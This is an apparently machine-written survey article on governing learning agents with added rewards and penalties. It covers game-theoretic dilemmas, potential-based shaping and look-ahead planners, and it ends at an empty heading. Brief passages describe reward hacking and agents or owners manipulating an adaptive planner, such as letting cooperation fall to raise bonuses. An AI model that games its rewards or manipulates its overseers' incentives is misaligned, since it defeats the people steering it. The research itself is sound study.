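# Governing learning agents with added rewards and penalties, and how strategic agents exploit such schemes

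## Learning agents, social dilemmas and the outside planner

When several learning agents share an environment and each pursues its own reward, they often all end up worse off than they could have been. An outside authority can try to change this by adding bonuses and sanctions to the agents' existing rewards, much as a city charges drivers for entering a crowded centre. Economists call the study of such schemes mechanism design, and *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) traces it to William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions. Artificial learners complicate the authority's task because their behaviour shifts with every added reward or penalty, so its observations of them are always slightly out of date.

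The literature also calls this authority a mediator, principal, governance or incentive designer, but "planner" is used here for all of them. In *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Mannheim, Oesterle (2024) raises three objections to governing by added rewards. The method assumes that different agents respond to the same reward in about the same way, the planner needs enough resources to maintain the policy until behaviour changes, and agents who foresee the policy can exploit it. Judging these objections requires understanding how the agents learn and what goes wrong when nobody intervenes.

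### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is simply a number. The rule by which it chooses actions, given what it observes, is its policy, and the rule may involve chance: "cooperate with probability one quarter" is a policy. The agent's aim is to make the discounted sum of its rewards as large as possible:

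G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much an agent values future rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps is worth about 0.35 now. An agent with γ = 0 values only the immediate reward, so it has no reason to give up anything now for better treatment later.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of an agent in the middle of a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value V of the middle cell, which is the expected discounted reward from there, satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is 0.976. The left-hand cell has a lower value, 0.857, because the agent takes longer to reach the same reward from there.

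### Several agents at once

A Markov game extends this picture to many agents. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent's reward therefore depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too. An action that brought a high reward earlier may bring a low one later, even if the environment itself hasn't changed. Oesterle notes that no known reinforcement learning algorithm always converges under these conditions.

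One can still ask where learning might come to rest. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no single agent gains by deviating alone. To check for one, hold everybody else's policy fixed and ask whether the remaining agent could do better, then repeat for each agent in turn. The definition is silent on whether the result is any good. For that one needs a separate yardstick, and the usual one is social welfare, the sum of the agents' own rewards. "Own" matters here: the sum leaves out whatever the planner adds, since otherwise a planner could raise welfare without limit just by handing out bonuses. (Whether it makes sense to add up different agents' rewards at all is a real question, and a later one.)

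Road traffic shows that an equilibrium can be far from the best outcome for the group. If every driver takes the route that is quickest for them, nobody can save time by switching, but total travel time may be well above what a different assignment of routes would give. Oesterle uses the transport engineers' terms for the two situations, user equilibrium and social optimum. The planner's job is to close the gap between them.

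### Three small games

The gap is easiest to study in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by an action that leaves all worse off if all take it. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) uses the standard human example, climate policy. Each nation's own emissions matter little, so each has reason to wait for the others to cut theirs. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) mentions a software example, in which crawlers collecting training data for language models competed to download from small code-hosting sites and knocked some of them offline.

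Most of the theory uses a much smaller game, with two agents, two actions (cooperate or defect) and a single round. When the agents' positions are symmetric, four rewards define the game. In the versions that Baumann and colleagues use in their experiments, mutual cooperation always gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. The temptation (the reward for defecting against a cooperator) and the sucker's payoff (the reward for cooperating against a defector) vary.

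Two differences between these payoffs measure the motives to defect. Greed is the temptation minus 3, which is what an agent gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Fear is 1 minus the sucker's payoff, which is what an agent avoids losing by defecting when the partner defects. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses both words strictly for differences in payoff and states that they do not refer to feelings. They should be read the same way when applied to software.

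| Game | Temptation | Sucker's payoff | Greed | Fear | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate; both defect |

Both motives are present in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting pays 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so an agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives a social welfare of 2, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

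Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Agents in this game have a motive to defect from greed but not from fear. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 3.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Against a defector, it gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Welfare in the equilibria in which one agent exploits the other is 5.5, slightly below the 6 from mutual cooperation.

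In Stag Hunt, two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or each catch a hare alone. Defecting on a cooperator yields 2 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Fear can still lead agents to defect, because an agent that expects its partner to defect does better by defecting too. Mutual defection is therefore also an equilibrium.

Other papers use different payoffs, but greed and fear keep the same signs. In Garrido-Merchán's Stag Hunt, hunters who take the stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who waits for the stag alone gets 1. Greed is therefore −1 and fear is 2.

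A single expression covers all three games. If the partner cooperates with probability q, switching from defection to cooperation changes an agent's expected reward by

−(q × greed + (1 − q) × fear).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this expression equals −1 for every q. In Chicken it is 1 − 1.5q, so the agent does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates less than two-thirds of the time. In Stag Hunt it is 2q − 1, so the agent does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates more than half the time. At exactly two-thirds in Chicken, or half in Stag Hunt, the agent is indifferent, and both agents cooperating at that rate is a further equilibrium, though a precarious one. A planner who adds rewards changes greed and fear, and so can change the sign of the expression.

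### Two models of a learner

What learners will do depends on how they learn, so knowing the equilibria is not enough to predict their behavior. The literature mostly uses two models of learning.

A gradient learner stores its policy as one or more adjustable numbers, θ. It works out which small change in θ would raise its expected reward V, and takes a small step in that direction:

θ ← θ + η∇V(θ)

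Here ∇V is the slope of the expected reward and η is the step size. Baumann and colleagues use agents of this kind, each with a single parameter θ and a probability of cooperating equal to e^θ/(1 + e^θ). For such an agent, the slope is p(1 − p) times the expression above, where p is its current probability of cooperating. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where that expression equals −1 and the agent cooperates a quarter of the time, the slope is 0.25 × 0.75 × (−1), or about −0.19. With a step size of 0.01, one update lowers the probability of cooperation by only about 0.035 percentage points, but every later update lowers it further.

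Baumann and colleagues started both agents at 25% cooperation, let them play 4,000 episodes without a planner, and averaged the results over ten runs. Mutual cooperation ended at 0.004% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 3.7% in Chicken and 0.004% in Stag Hunt. Welfare was 2.02, 5.44 and 2.00 respectively, out of a possible 6 in each game.

The poor Stag Hunt result depends on where the agents started. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in that game, but the agents missed it because they started with a 25% probability of cooperating, below the 50% needed for cooperation to be the better choice. Had both started at 60%, cooperation would have risen instead of fallen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no starting point helps. In Chicken, both agents cooperate more at first, but as they near two-thirds, any small difference between them widens until one mostly defects and the other mostly cooperates. The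 welfare of 5.44 fits that outcome, since it is close to the 5.5 they would get if one always defected and the other always cooperated.

The other model specifies a result and leaves the procedure open. An agent's regret after T rounds is the reward it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, with everybody else's actions held as they were, minus the reward it did earn:

Regret(T) = maxₐ Σₜ r(a, others' actions in round t) − Σₜ r(what was actually played in round t)

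A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than time T, so that Regret(T)/T shrinks to zero. Many different algorithms qualify, including multiplicative weights, which gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the reward it would have earned so far. Its regret grows only as the square root of T, as Garrido-Merchán notes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent's regret is the number of rounds in which it cooperated. This is because the best fixed action in hindsight is always to defect, and cooperating in a round earns exactly 1 less than defecting, whatever the partner does. An agent that cooperated in 30 of 100 rounds has a regret of 30, or 0.3 per round. A no-regret learner has to bring its regret per round down to zero, so without a planner it must almost entirely stop cooperating.

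In other games a no-regret learner is harder to predict, because the guarantee concerns averages over time and its current policy may never settle. Garrido-Merchán had two agents play rock-paper-scissors using multiplicative weights, starting near the equilibrium in which each agent plays every move a third of the time. After 2,000 steps, their distance from the equilibrium had grown from 0.036 to 1.2 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities.

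The gradient model gives a planner more precise predictions but requires more knowledge of the agents. To predict a gradient learner's next step, the planner must know or estimate its policy and step size. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium (2023)* assumes only that the planner knows the game and some bound on the agents' regret that grows more slowly than time. Neither model describes agents that look ahead. A gradient learner follows the slope of its payoff at its current policy. The regret formula holds everyone else's past actions fixed, so it ignores how the partner or the planner would have responded to different behaviour. A strategic agent takes those responses into account, which makes it much harder to govern.

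### Repetition, and agents made of language models

An obvious objection is that real agents meet more than once. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that remembers past play can cooperate until its partner defects and then defect for good. Against such a partner, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defection earns 4 in the current round and 1 in every later round. With the payoffs above, the threat of permanent defection therefore makes cooperation the better choice whenever γ is at least one third.

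But learners may not find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists, as Stag Hunt showed. Piche and colleagues tested this on agents built from large language models, which might be expected to cooperate more because they have learned from many human discussions of fairness. The team trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning, each agent maximising its own reward, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they removed the game's name and relabelled the actions A and B, so that the models could not just repeat textbook answers. In every game average rewards fell to the level of greedy play. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI without this training, which was run with little reasoning effort and cooperated too readily. The tests covered only 2025 models in two-player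 games, but they show that the drift towards defection is not limited to agents with one adjustable number.

### What a planner can change

Oesterle argues that agents in a one-off dilemma lack the tools to resolve it themselves. To make cooperation the better choice, an agent needs either a credible threat of later punishment or a way to make agreements binding, and the game itself allows neither. Human communities supply these from outside the game through contracts, courts and police. The planner represents these institutions in the formal model.

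Oesterle identifies four points where an outside party could intervene in the loop between agents and environment: the agents' observations, their rewards, the actions available to them, and the environment's response. Oesterle considers interventions on observations and on the environment's response rather artificial, which leaves adding rewards and forbidding actions. A planner with access to the agents' internal workings could also rebuild them so that they cooperate of their own accord.

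Rebuilding the agents can work very well. Piche and colleagues then trained their language models with Advantage Alignment, a modified learning rule that takes into account how an agent's actions affect its partner's interests. The resulting agents cooperated with cooperators and stopped cooperating with greedy agents. But this approach requires someone who can retrain the agents and keep them that way, and it is hard to see who that would be when the agents belong to different owners, each of whom would profit from a greedier one. Oesterle prefers forbidding actions because it leaves the agents as they are, though it requires the power to block an action outright. A planner who adds rewards needs neither kind of control, but must be able to see what the agents do and to give or take away something that matters to them.

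## What it means to govern by adding rewards

A planner who governs by adding rewards leaves the environment as it is and changes only what the agents receive for acting in it. Suppose the agents are in state s, take the joint action a and arrive in state s′. Agent i then receives

r′ᵢ = rᵢ(s, a, s′) + bᵢ(o)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, o is what the planner observed of the agents' behaviour, and bᵢ is the amount the planner adds, a bonus if positive and a sanction if negative. The states, the available actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another stay the same. The planner may fix bᵢ in advance or revise it as behaviour changes.

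Suppose the planner in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives each agent an extra reward b for cooperating, whatever its partner does. Greed and fear both fall from 1 to 1 − b, so switching from defection to cooperation changes an agent's reward by b − 1. With a bonus of 0.9, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, but with a bonus of 1.1, mutual cooperation is. Oesterle warns that interventions often have such abrupt effects. Rewarding or penalising a single action may leave the equilibrium unchanged or change it completely, so a planner can't count on finding the right amount by small adjustments.

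The effect of a bonus also depends on which behaviour triggers it. If the planner pays each agent 1.5 only when both cooperate, greed drops to −0.5, but fear stays at 1 because an agent that cooperates alone still gets 0. This turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but gradient learners that both start out cooperating less than two-thirds of the time will still learn to defect.

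Sanctions work by the same arithmetic, and Garrido-Merchán gives a road toll as an example. Drivers choose between two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Since the second road is never slower, everyone ends up on it and the trip takes an hour. If the drivers split evenly, the average would be 45 minutes. With a toll worth x hours on the second road, drivers treat it as if it took 2x hours. This equals the hour on the first road when x is one half, so the drivers split evenly.

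Average travel time falls by a quarter, but the drivers are no better off once the toll is counted. Those on the second road drive for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, and those on the first road still drive for an hour. The whole gain goes to the planner as revenue, unless the planner returns it to the drivers.

### Shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

Oesterle calls this method reward shaping, but much of the reinforcement learning literature uses that name for a method with a different aim, which is to help an agent learn. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives the example of a soccer player that receives a reward only when someone scores. The player gets little information about which of its many earlier moves helped, so a designer may add small rewards along the way.

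The danger is that the agent learns to collect the hints. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, point to earlier work on a bicycle-riding agent, where badly chosen hints made it profitable to go round in circles. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′

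F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state of higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving away from it costs something. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so they cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent can't change. Lu and colleagues require the potential to be zero in any state where an episode ends, because otherwise an agent could keep a bonus by ending in a state with high potential.

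When the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping lowers the expected return of every policy an agent might use from the same starting state by Φ(s₀), so it doesn't change which policy is better. Since this is true of every agent, a combination of policies is an equilibrium with shaping exactly when it is one without. Devlin and Kudenko proved this in 2011, and it holds however many agents receive the shaped reward. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same argument for its own potentials.

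Lu and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward depends only on the present and next states and lacks the potential form, there may be some environment in which it changes the equilibria. It need not change the equilibria of a given game, however. The bonus of 0.9 above lacks the potential form and still leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma with its one bad equilibrium. *ARMS* (2026) shows that other reward changes preserve the equilibria in deterministic settings, where each agent's reward can be replaced with any other that produces the same ordering.

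### Choosing among equilibria

Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a short two-agent game. The first agent starts by choosing between a safe branch, with a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Failing to match is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could have taken the safe 9.

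The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each state. Devlin and Kudenko ran 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times.

| Added reward | Where the agents ended up |
|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72% of cases |
| Potentials that favour matching | Matching in 100% |
| Potentials that favour failing to match | The safe branch; matching in 0% |
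| Ordinary bonuses for failing to match | Failing to match |

The potentials that favoured matching were 5 for the starting state, 10 for the risky branch and 15 for a successful match. The discount factor was 1, so the cancellation is easy to check. Agents that match collect 5 and 5 on the way and lose 15 when they leave the last state, for a total of −5. Agents that take the safe branch lose 5 at the first step and gain nothing afterwards, which is also −5. (This takes the potential to be zero once the episode is over.)

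Shaping adds the same total on every route, but it still changes how agents learn because the bonuses arrive early and the agents discover only later that they have to give them back. Devlin and Kudenko proved that a shaped Q-learner behaves just like an unshaped one whose initial estimates for each state are higher by that state's potential. Shaping therefore gives learners a different starting point, which can affect which equilibrium they reach when there are several. It should have no effect on a gradient learner that computes the exact slope of its expected reward, since subtracting a constant doesn't change a slope.

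The table also shows how much difference the guarantee makes. With bad potentials, the agents settled for 9 per episode instead of 10. The ordinary bonuses included 30 for reaching the state where the agents fail to match, which more than offset the loss of 10 there. Agents given these bonuses ended up with an own reward of −10, 20 less than they could have had.

In Stag Hunt, potential-based shaping might move learners past the 50% threshold and into cooperation, but only if the game has some intermediate state, such as both hunters waiting in the forest, to which the designer can attach a potential. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium under any potential. The repeated version is more hopeful because it also has cooperative equilibria if the agents are patient enough. Devlin and Kudenko cite an experiment on it by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman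 (2008), in which one shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a policy with a higher average reward for the pair.

A planner who wants to remove a dilemma must therefore use added rewards that change the equilibria. Garrido-Merchán's example gives each agent the sum of both agents' rewards. With the payoffs used here, an agent then gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 if exactly one of them cooperates and 2 for mutual defection, so it always does better by cooperating. Garrido-Merchán adds that whoever does this should report it as a change to the problem, because the agents are now playing a different game rather than learning to play the original one faster.

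### Who owns the agents

The formula for r′ᵢ covers two situations that people often confuse. In the first, a developer trains all the agents and writes their rewards. The bonus is then a number in a program, so the developer can double it, or give each agent the sum of everyone's rewards, without spending any money. The developer can also read the agents' policies, restart their training or replace the learning rule.

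In the other situation, the agents belong to different owners and the planner runs something they share, such as a road network or a marketplace. An owner's agent will respond only to a bonus the owner wants, such as money or priority in a queue, and the planner has to get that bonus from somewhere. As Oesterle puts it, a strong incentive takes enough money, and a planner who could create unlimited amounts would soon make the money worthless. The planner also needs a way to collect sanctions, and owners who dislike them may be able to take their agents elsewhere.

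The difference in how much reward is added is large even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents cooperate, giving each its partner's reward on top of its own adds 6 per round. Giving each just over 1 for cooperating has the same effect on behaviour and adds just over 2. This difference matters to a planner who pays real money, but expense gives a developer no reason to prefer one scheme over the other.

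Some cases are mixed. A firm might train its delivery agents with bonuses that cost it nothing, so that they don't block one another, and then send them onto roads where a city charges real tolls. The firm is the planner during training and one of the governed owners on the roads.

### Related schemes

Several other methods also use incentives but differ from added rewards in what the authority observes or who pays. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, agents report their preferences, and the authority selects the outcome and computes each agent's payment from the other agents' reports. Oesterle points out that this requires the authority to work out the best actions for everyone, which can be computationally infeasible. A planner who adds rewards lets agents choose their own actions and responds to what they do.

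A contract is closer to governing by added rewards. In the standard economic model, which Garrido-Merchán compares with delegating a task to a learned policy, one party offers a worker a payment scheme, the worker chooses how hard to work, and the first party sees only a noisy result. The two agree on the scheme beforehand, and the worker can refuse it. A planner, by contrast, sets the amounts without anyone's agreement and may revise them at any time. But if the planner promises a fixed schedule of bonuses to agents that are free to leave, the scheme differs little from a contract.

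Agents can also give each other incentives. One may reward another for cooperating or punish it for defecting. The agent giving the incentive has its own reward at stake, so it will give one only when that serves its interests. An agent can even influence its partner without such incentives, by choosing its actions based on what the partner will learn from them. Garrido-Merchán discusses such methods under the name opponent shaping. In some systems the sanctions enforce norms, which agents can break but are penalised for breaking. Oesterle notes that these can come from an outside authority or from the agents themselves, but that in either case the agents must be able to recognise a norm and take it into account.

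Oesterle compares forbidding an action to attaching a reward of minus infinity to it. A ban therefore resembles an extreme penalty, but the planner can impose it without knowing how much an agent minds losing a given amount. Oesterle also sketches a hybrid in which a city closes some of its parking spaces. Drivers may still do whatever they like, but some choices become less attractive. This falls outside the definition used here because the city has changed the environment without adding a reward or penalty.

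### Oesterle's argument

The method works only if agents respond alike to the same reward (comparability) and the planner has sufficient means. This is because the planner has to choose amounts that will change the behaviour of agents it doesn't know, and may have to increase them before anything changes. Oesterle's first two objections are that many applications violate these conditions. The third, manipulability, is a danger even where both conditions hold.

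**Comparability.** This assumption is about how agents respond to added rewards, not about whether their rewards can be summed to measure welfare, although the word "comparability" suggests both. It is often false for an outside planner because owners differ in how much they want what the planner offers, which is why Oesterle's traffic experiment has drivers value money differently. But the method can still work when responses vary a good deal. An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that values the planner's currency half as much as its own reward will cooperate for a bonus above 2 instead of 1. The planner can pay everyone the higher amount, so unequal responses make governing more expensive, and make it impossible only if some agent doesn't care about the currency at all.

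A developer avoids most of this by writing the bonus into the number that the agent maximises, so one unit of bonus counts exactly as much as one unit of the agent's own reward. Agents may still respond at different speeds. For the gradient learners described earlier, the slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current probability of cooperating. The same bonus therefore moves an agent that cooperates 25% of the time about 19 times as fast as one that cooperates 1% of the time, though giving the slower agent more time may be enough to deal with this.

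The abstract of Oesterle's thesis refers to "unlimited governance means", but the argument in the thesis needs only sufficient means, which is a more plausible assumption. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a bonus of just over 2 per round raises welfare from 2 to 6, so the planner could fund the bonus if it had some way to recover part of the gain. A harder problem is that the bonus must continue even after the agents cooperate. Greed and fear return to 1 as soon as it ends, and agents that are still learning will drift back to defection.

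None of this costs a developer anything, and the developer can also end the training while the agents are cooperating. But it still has to limit the size of its bonuses, because a large enough one can make agents sacrifice the reward they were supposed to earn, as happened with the bonus of 30 in Devlin and Kudenko's experiment.

**Manipulability.** An agent can exploit a planner in this sense only if its present behaviour affects later bonuses or sanctions. That can't happen if the planner fixes the amounts in advance and sticks to them. A developer who revises the amounts can often remove the agents' incentive to influence the revisions, for example by making them only between episodes if each agent's training objective covers a single episode.

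Developers do face a simpler form of exploitation, usually called reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Garrido-Merchán compares it to a contractor taking advantage of a badly written contract. The agent needs only a flaw in the reward and doesn't have to anticipate what the planner will do.

An outside planner has fewer defences. It can't choose how far ahead the agents look, and the owners can study its rule, record how it reacts and retrain their agents accordingly. An owner who notices that the planner raises the bonus whenever cooperation falls has a reason to let cooperation fall.

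## How a planner learns which bonuses and sanctions to set

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner can find the right bonus by subtraction because it knows the payoffs. A planner running a road network or a marketplace seldom knows the agents' payoffs, and a bonus or sanction that works today may fail once the agents have learned something new. The planner therefore has to learn the amounts from the agents' responses.

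A planner trained as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, with payments as its actions and social welfare as its reward, gets its feedback too late. Welfare here depends only on what the agents do, not on the payments, and a payment changes their behaviour only in later episodes, after they have learned from it. As Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, the planner's reward in an episode therefore carries no information about the payments it made in that episode. The planner can learn only by luck, if it happens to repeat an earlier payment just as the benefits of that payment arrive.

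Yang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small game called Escape Room. An agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. A bonus of slightly more than 1 for pulling the lever solves the game, and the planner could offer anything between 0 and 2. In eight runs, a planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded once, with the same random seed that the team had used to tune the planner's settings.

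### Looking one step ahead

Baumann and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the planner predict the agents' next update and choose payments that improve it. They adapted the idea from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster and colleagues, 2017), in which an agent shapes its partner's learning to its own advantage. The planner does the same calculation to benefit the whole group.

Let θᵢ be the policy parameters of agent i and w the parameters that determine the planner's payments. Vᵢ is the agent's expected own reward, Bᵢ is the payment it can expect from the planner, and V is social welfare, the sum of all the Vᵢ. The derivation starts from the gradient learner described earlier, which now follows the slope of its total reward:

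Δθᵢ = ηᵢ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Bᵢ)

Here ∇ᵢ is the slope with respect to the agent's own parameters, and ηᵢ is its step size. The planner wants to maximise welfare after this update. If the update is small, a straight-line approximation is good enough:

V(θ + Δθ) ≈ V(θ) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV(θ)

The planner then asks how this quantity changes with w. Current welfare V(θ) doesn't depend on w at all, which is why ordinary reinforcement learning had nothing to work with. The agents' own rewards don't depend on it either. Only the payment part of each agent's update does, so the slope for the planner is

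Σᵢ ηᵢ(∇w∇ᵢBᵢ) · ∇ᵢV

To calculate how its bonuses and sanctions affect welfare, the planner multiplies, for each agent, the effect of those settings on the agent's learning by the effect of the agent's policy on welfare. The planner then adjusts the settings slightly in the direction that increases welfare, the agents make their own updates, and the process repeats.

To discourage the planner from overpaying, Baumann and colleagues subtract a cost term α‖B‖ from its objective, where ‖B‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared expected payments and α sets the weight of this cost.

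### One update by hand

Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate with probability p = 0.25 and have a step size of 0.01. The planner has a single parameter, a bonus b that it pays an agent for cooperating, whatever the partner does.

Switching to cooperation changes an agent's total reward by b − 1. The agent's slope is p(1 − p) times that, or 0.1875(b − 1), so its parameter changes by 0.001875(b − 1). Social welfare in this game is 2 plus 2 for every cooperator, which makes it 3 at present. Its slope with respect to either agent's parameter is 2 × 0.1875 = 0.375. Adding the effects of both agents gives

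welfare after the update ≈ 3 + 2 × 0.375 × 0.001875(b − 1) = 3 + 0.0014(b − 1)

Without a bonus, the planner can expect welfare to fall by 0.0014. With a bonus b of 1, welfare stays the same, and with a larger bonus it rises. The slope of this expected change with respect to b is 0.0014, so the planner raises the bonus. An ordinary reinforcement learner in the planner's place would observe a welfare of 3 for every value of b.

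With the cost parameter of 0.0002 that Baumann and colleagues used, the cost term reduces the slope by only 0.00007. Once both agents have learned to cooperate 95% of the time, they have little left to learn, so a higher bonus improves welfare by only 0.00009 per unit. Its cost has meanwhile risen to 0.00027 per unit, because the planner now pays the bonus almost every round. The planner therefore starts to cut the bonus.

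The steps are tiny. If the planner's own step size is also 0.01, the first update raises the bonus by about 0.000013, so a planner with one parameter would need a much larger step size than the agents to reach 1 in a reasonable time. (The planner in the actual experiments was a small neural network with several parameters, so these step sizes don't carry over to it.)

### Results in the three games

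Baumann and colleagues ran their planner for 4,000 episodes, the same number in which the agents had learned to defect without it. They limited each agent's bonus or penalty to 3 and again averaged the results over ten runs. They then switched the planner off and let the agents continue for another 4,000 episodes. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation at the end of each stage.

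| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After the planner was switched off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

With the planner, welfare came within 0.04 of the maximum of 6 in every game. Whether cooperation continued without the planner depended on each game's equilibria. In Stag Hunt, the planner only had to get the agents past the 50% threshold for them to keep cooperating, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation collapsed.

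In some runs, one agent must have gone back to defecting after the switch-off while its partner was still cooperating fairly often. Average welfare after the switch-off was 2.60, which means that the agents still cooperated about 15% of the time on average. If both agents had cooperated equally often in every run, mutual cooperation would have occurred at least 2.25% of the time, well above the 0.48% observed.

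The Chicken result is harder to interpret because the runs had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Greed is only half as strong in Chicken as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so many runs were probably still drifting away from cooperation when the experiment ended.

The team also tried two more realistic versions of the planner. One could only redistribute rewards between the agents, so its payments always summed to zero. The other had to estimate the slopes from the episodes it observed instead of calculating them exactly. The next table shows mutual cooperation and, in brackets, the average amount the planner handed out per round.

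| Planner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact slopes, any payments | 98.7% (0.77) | 99.0% (0.41) | 99.1% (0.45) |
| Exact slopes, redistribution only | 91.4% (0.61) | 98.9% (0.31) | 69.2% (0.19) |
| Estimated slopes, any payments | 61.3% (3.31) | 52.2% (2.65) | 96.0% (4.89) |

The averages in the first row include the early episodes, when the planner gave out the most reward. It first rewarded cooperation and later relied on sanctions for defection. Because it rarely had to impose these sanctions, the amount it gave out approached zero.

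Redistribution worked worst in Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best intervention there makes mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, which transfers between the agents can't do. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the planner takes an amount t from a lone defector and gives it to a lone cooperator, greed and fear both fall by t, exactly as with a bonus of t for cooperating. A transfer of slightly more than 1 would be enough in Stag Hunt too.

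The spread of the results suggests that the planner sometimes acted too slowly. The average of 69.2% has a standard deviation of 45.3 points, which is what seven runs at 99% and three at zero would produce. In Stag Hunt, an agent that cooperates alone adds nothing to welfare, so the look-ahead slope shrinks as cooperation falls. If the agents stop cooperating before the transfers are large enough, the slope becomes so small that the planner barely increases them.

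The version with estimated slopes is the most relevant to practice, but its results are much weaker. Its planner must multiply two noisy estimates: its own influence on the agent and the agent's influence on welfare. It paid between four and eleven times as much as the exact planner and, outside Stag Hunt, got much less cooperation. Even in Stag Hunt, it paid 4.89 per round to raise welfare by about 4.

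Baumann and colleagues also tested a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten agents. Payoffs ranged from 0 for a lone cooperator to 4 for a lone defector, and each agent received 3 if all cooperated or 1 if all defected. The agents learned to cooperate when the planner was present and to defect when it was absent, so the rule isn't limited to pairs of agents.

### The Coin Game

These games all last a single round and have no states. In his 2022 thesis, Baumann tried the rule on the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid of nine cells and pick up red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 for each coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The cooperative policy is to take only coins of one's own colour. If both agents take everything, half of the coins are the wrong colour, and the expected reward is zero.

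The planner saw the state and all the actions, and it received the exact value function that each agent used in learning. Baumann also stabilised the training in several ways, such as limiting the influence of unusually large steps. Even with these advantages, no run reached full cooperation. Over 250,000 episodes and five runs, welfare ended somewhat above zero, but the amount varied widely between runs. In some runs one agent did much better than the other, and in one an agent did much worse than if both had grabbed every coin. Baumann suspects that the planner was rewarding agents for taking coins of any colour and had not learned to distinguish between colours. He calls the results mixed and the training brittle.

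Yang and colleagues had similar trouble when they extended the rule from one-round games to games with states, where it became numerically unstable. By 2022, the look-ahead rule had been convincingly demonstrated only in very small games. Other researchers had meanwhile tried other methods.

### Searching with simulated learners

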